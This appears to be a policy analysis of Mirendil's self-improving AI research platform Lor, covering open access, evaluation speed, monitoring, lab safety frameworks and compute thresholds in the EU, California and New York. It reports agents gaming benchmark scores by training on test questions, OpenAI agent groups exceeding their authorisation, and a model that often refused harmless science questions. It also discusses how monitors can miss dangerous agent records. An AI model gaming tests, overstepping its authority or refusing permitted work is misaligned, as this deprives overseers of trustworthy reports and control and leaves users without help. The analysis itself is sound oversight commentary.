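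Mirendil doesn't plan to keep many such people. According to Summify, the founders think a research team could shrink from hundreds to as few as two, and that even a small cut in human oversight makes agents much more effective. Bornstein and Aubakirova expect the system to make "more and more progress without human intervention". Neyshabur's definition describes Mirendil fairly well today, but the strict one is closer to what its investors hope it will become.

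Peter Salib, a law professor, thinks the strict version may be less dangerous than people usually assume. On a Lawfare podcast about his paper "AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve", he argued that the danger falls if an AI system can understand the risks of self-improvement before it can carry it out. Such a system would have the same reason to hesitate as people do, because its successor might not share its goals. This argument does little to reduce the risk from a platform like Lor, where agents train models because a user has told them to. A system would also lose its reason to hesitate once it knew how to pass on its goals reliably.

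### The case for wide access

According to Wright, Mirendil thinks the real problem is that a few rich laboratories control access to self-improving AI. Scientists build on one another's published work, while AI laboratories keep their best code to themselves. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Fable 5 were so strict that the model often refused harmless scientific questions. The company also shut the model down soon after its June release, in response to an order from the Trump administration. Newer versions have since gone on sale, but a biology group in the middle of a project at the time would have had good reason to want its own model.

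The founders would address the risks by making the tools safer instead of limiting who can use them. The principle is reasonable, but its value depends on what the safer tools are, and the summary of their interview gives no details.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, has made a more political argument for open access, which Willison (2026) quoted in June. Howard says that if the aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, only the laboratory with the best model should be barred from using it for frontier research. Everyone else could then catch up without moving the frontier. He accuses Anthropic of doing the opposite, and so advancing the frontier and increasing its own power.

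The proposal might not stop the frontier from advancing, because a competitor that used the best model to catch up could also overtake it. The new leader would then have to stop, but the others could overtake it in the same way. Howard doesn't want a slowdown, though, and his point about power, which is Mirendil's best argument, still holds. A laboratory that uses its best model for research and withholds it from others may gain an advantage that grows with each model, while outsiders have little idea how large it is.

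### Can safeguards keep up?

METR's model evaluations take at least one to two weeks. That is manageable if a lab finishes a new model every six months, but if it finishes one every month, a two-week evaluation takes up nearly half the time before the next model arrives, and the lab will be tempted to test less.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* argues that automated research would by default concentrate on whatever can be measured, and so make existing problems worse. If agents trained on automatic scores train their successors the same way, they could pass on a habit of gaming the score. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* have already gamed their scores by training their models on the test questions.

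Jeff Clune, a researcher at Recursive, accepts that the risks are real but argues in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so the people who care most about safety should work on it. This is a decent reason for a careful researcher to join Recursive or Mirendil, but a poor one for selling the technology widely, because a product for every scientist and engineer will also reach careless ones. Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, people can still influence when it arrives, and an extra two years could be very useful to those working on safeguards.

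Agents can speed up safety research too, but it would probably accelerate less than the research that makes models more capable. Agents will probably speed up safety work where a computer can check the answer. Lor's agents, for example, found and repaired a security flaw overnight. But no program can yet confirm that a model will behave well when nobody is watching, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful.

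### More developers

If each of n developers has an independent chance p of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, that is about 5% for five developers and 87% for 200.

The calculation exaggerates the danger of wide access because it treats all developers as equally dangerous. Most of Lor's customers would train narrow models, and a faulty drift detector for robot arms can't do much harm outside the factory. The developers to worry about are those who could get near the frontier, and so far the cost of chips has kept their number small. Staffing is already less of an obstacle. Recursive had fewer than 30 employees when it announced $650 million in funding in May, according to The Next Web.

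Even a single customer could cause harm by deliberately misusing Lor. Mirendil can choose its users while Lor is invitation-only, and could later check customers' identities and limit what unknown ones run. Model suppliers such as Anthropic add their own restrictions. But Lor also works with open models, whose developers can't see what the models are doing on other people's computers.

Mirendil's supporters can reply that concentrating AI research in a few companies is more dangerous. Having fewer capable developers makes accidents less likely, but it also makes it easier for those developers to abuse their power. If one company's automated researchers were years ahead of everyone else's, competitors couldn't check its claims, and even a government might struggle to restrain it.

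The big laboratories' hold on AI is a serious risk, and it is hard to compare with the risk of accidents because nobody has good numbers for either. Mirendil's tools reduce it only if they let outsiders come reasonably close to those laboratories, and Lor's customers may lack the compute to do that. If they do catch up, many more organisations will have a dangerous technology. Mirendil can't easily argue that its tools are powerful enough to break the laboratories' hold on AI but too weak to need strict controls.

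Outside evaluators and governments can limit a laboratory's power without giving everyone the same tools. Evaluators can inspect its research, as METR has done at Anthropic, and governments can require it to report what it uses its models for. These measures would make it harder for a laboratory to pull ahead in secret, though they wouldn't give scientists better tools.

### Who checks the agents?

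Even an honest and careful customer may not know what its agents have done. Prime Intellect's agents sent one another 16,758 messages while they rewrote a single program. The project took two weeks, but at one minute per message, a person would need 279 hours, or seven working weeks, to read them all. Someone supervising 100 agents over an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each.

In several serious incidents in 2026, groups of agents at OpenAI went beyond what anyone had authorised. OpenAI has far more people to watch its agents than a chemistry group would have.

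The usual reply is that software can do most of the monitoring. Suppose agents produce 1,000 records of their work and one contains something dangerous. A person who reads 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If a monitoring model flags 90% of dangerous records and 1% of harmless ones, it will flag about 11 records, and a person who reads all of them has a 90% chance of finding the dangerous one.

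That is a large improvement, and it makes small teams with hundreds of agents much easier to defend. But the 90% is invented, and the true figure is hard to measure for behaviour nobody has seen before. A monitor based on the same model as the agents may miss the same things they do, although Lor's users can choose a different model.

If agents are more productive with less oversight, Mirendil will have a commercial incentive to require less oversight. Customers will want the productivity, and most of them will never see the rare failure that the extra checking would have prevented.

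### What the big laboratories have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a safety framework that lists the abilities that would make the company's models dangerous and describes what the company will do when a model develops them. All three frameworks cover automated AI research. The table gives the thresholds the companies set in 2025.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
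|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company | AI progress speeds up so much that one year brings two years' worth at the 2018–2024 rate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | a model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024 | a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
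| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | a model can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model at the lower level, High. At the higher level, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. This matters for automated research because a laboratory could use a model it never releases to build the next one. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

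Anthropic has changed its policy more, substantially rewriting it in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside review, and separately sets out Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry.

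These thresholds no longer look remote. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is close to the higher Anthropic threshold in the table, although METR used a later baseline and a different measure. OpenAI's "automated research intern" sounds a lot like the assistant described in OpenAI's lower threshold.

The companies also largely decide for themselves whether they have crossed a line. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in GPT-5.5's system card, the document in which OpenAI reports the model's tests and risks. Outside organisations helped test the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. The paper also criticises OpenAI's framework for never defining the safeguards that a Critical model would need. If so, the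 company could reach that level before anyone knows which safeguards are required.

Mirendil appears to have published nothing comparable. Its website's menu links to pages about jobs, news and the company but not safety, and its Series A announcement doesn't mention the subject. Accounts of Mirendil-Base, Fern and Lor describe no safety framework, system card or outside safety test. The company may have internal rules. But its size is a weak reason for not publishing any, since Magic, which also wants to automate AI research without a big laboratory's resources, has a safety page in its main menu.

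The big laboratories' frameworks can't fill this gap. Anthropic tests what Claude can do, but a customer might have Claude plan an experiment on Lor, an open model write the code and 200 agents run it. The combination could be better at AI research than any of the models developers tested separately, and Mirendil is the company best placed to find out whether it is.

### Which laws apply to Mirendil?

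The main AI laws in Europe, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models need special attention.

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if it can produce language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. Its developer must write technical documentation, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also notify the Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply.

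California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report on each new frontier model they release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended this year and now closely follows California's law, with the same compute threshold and the heaviest duties for companies above the same revenue.

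The next table applies these thresholds to Mirendil's models, assuming that each model trains on 20 trillion tokens and uses just under 4% of its parameters for each token, the same share as Kimi K3.

| Model | Total parameters | Training compute, in FLOP | EU systemic risk (10²⁵) | California and New York (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirendil-Base | 100–500 billion | 0.5–2 × 10²⁴ | below | below |
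| Mirendil-Base-Large | 0.5–2 trillion | 2–9 × 10²⁴ | below, perhaps narrowly | below |
| Mirendil-Base-XL | 2–10 trillion | 9–45 × 10²⁴ | probably above | below |

Mirendil-Base is therefore big enough for the EU's basic duties to apply if Mirendil offers it or Fern in the EU. Fern accepts ordinary text as well as code, so any argument that a code model isn't general-purpose looks weak. The whole $10 million budget would have bought between 3 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Mirendil-Base could have passed 10²⁵ only if chips were cheap and most of the money went into the final run.

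XL would add to Mirendil's obligations in Europe by requiring the company to assess the model's risks and report on them to the Commission. It would probably change nothing in California or New York. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $174 million, so Mirendil could afford one with its new money. Even if it did such a run, California wouldn't require a safety framework until the company had $500 million in revenue, and Mirendil hasn't disclosed any revenue.

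None of these thresholds depends on how many agents a company runs or how much research they do without supervision. Lor could therefore help thousands of customers train models without coming near any of the thresholds. The chemistry group in the earlier example would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to adapt a model to its reactions, a tiny fraction of the EU's lowest threshold. It makes sense for a model of chemical reactions to fall below that threshold, but so would a small model that a customer had trained to be unusually good at AI research.

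Better training methods also weaken the thresholds. Magic says it matched DeepSeek's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. With the same savings, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its abilities, but would first have to know what the model can do.
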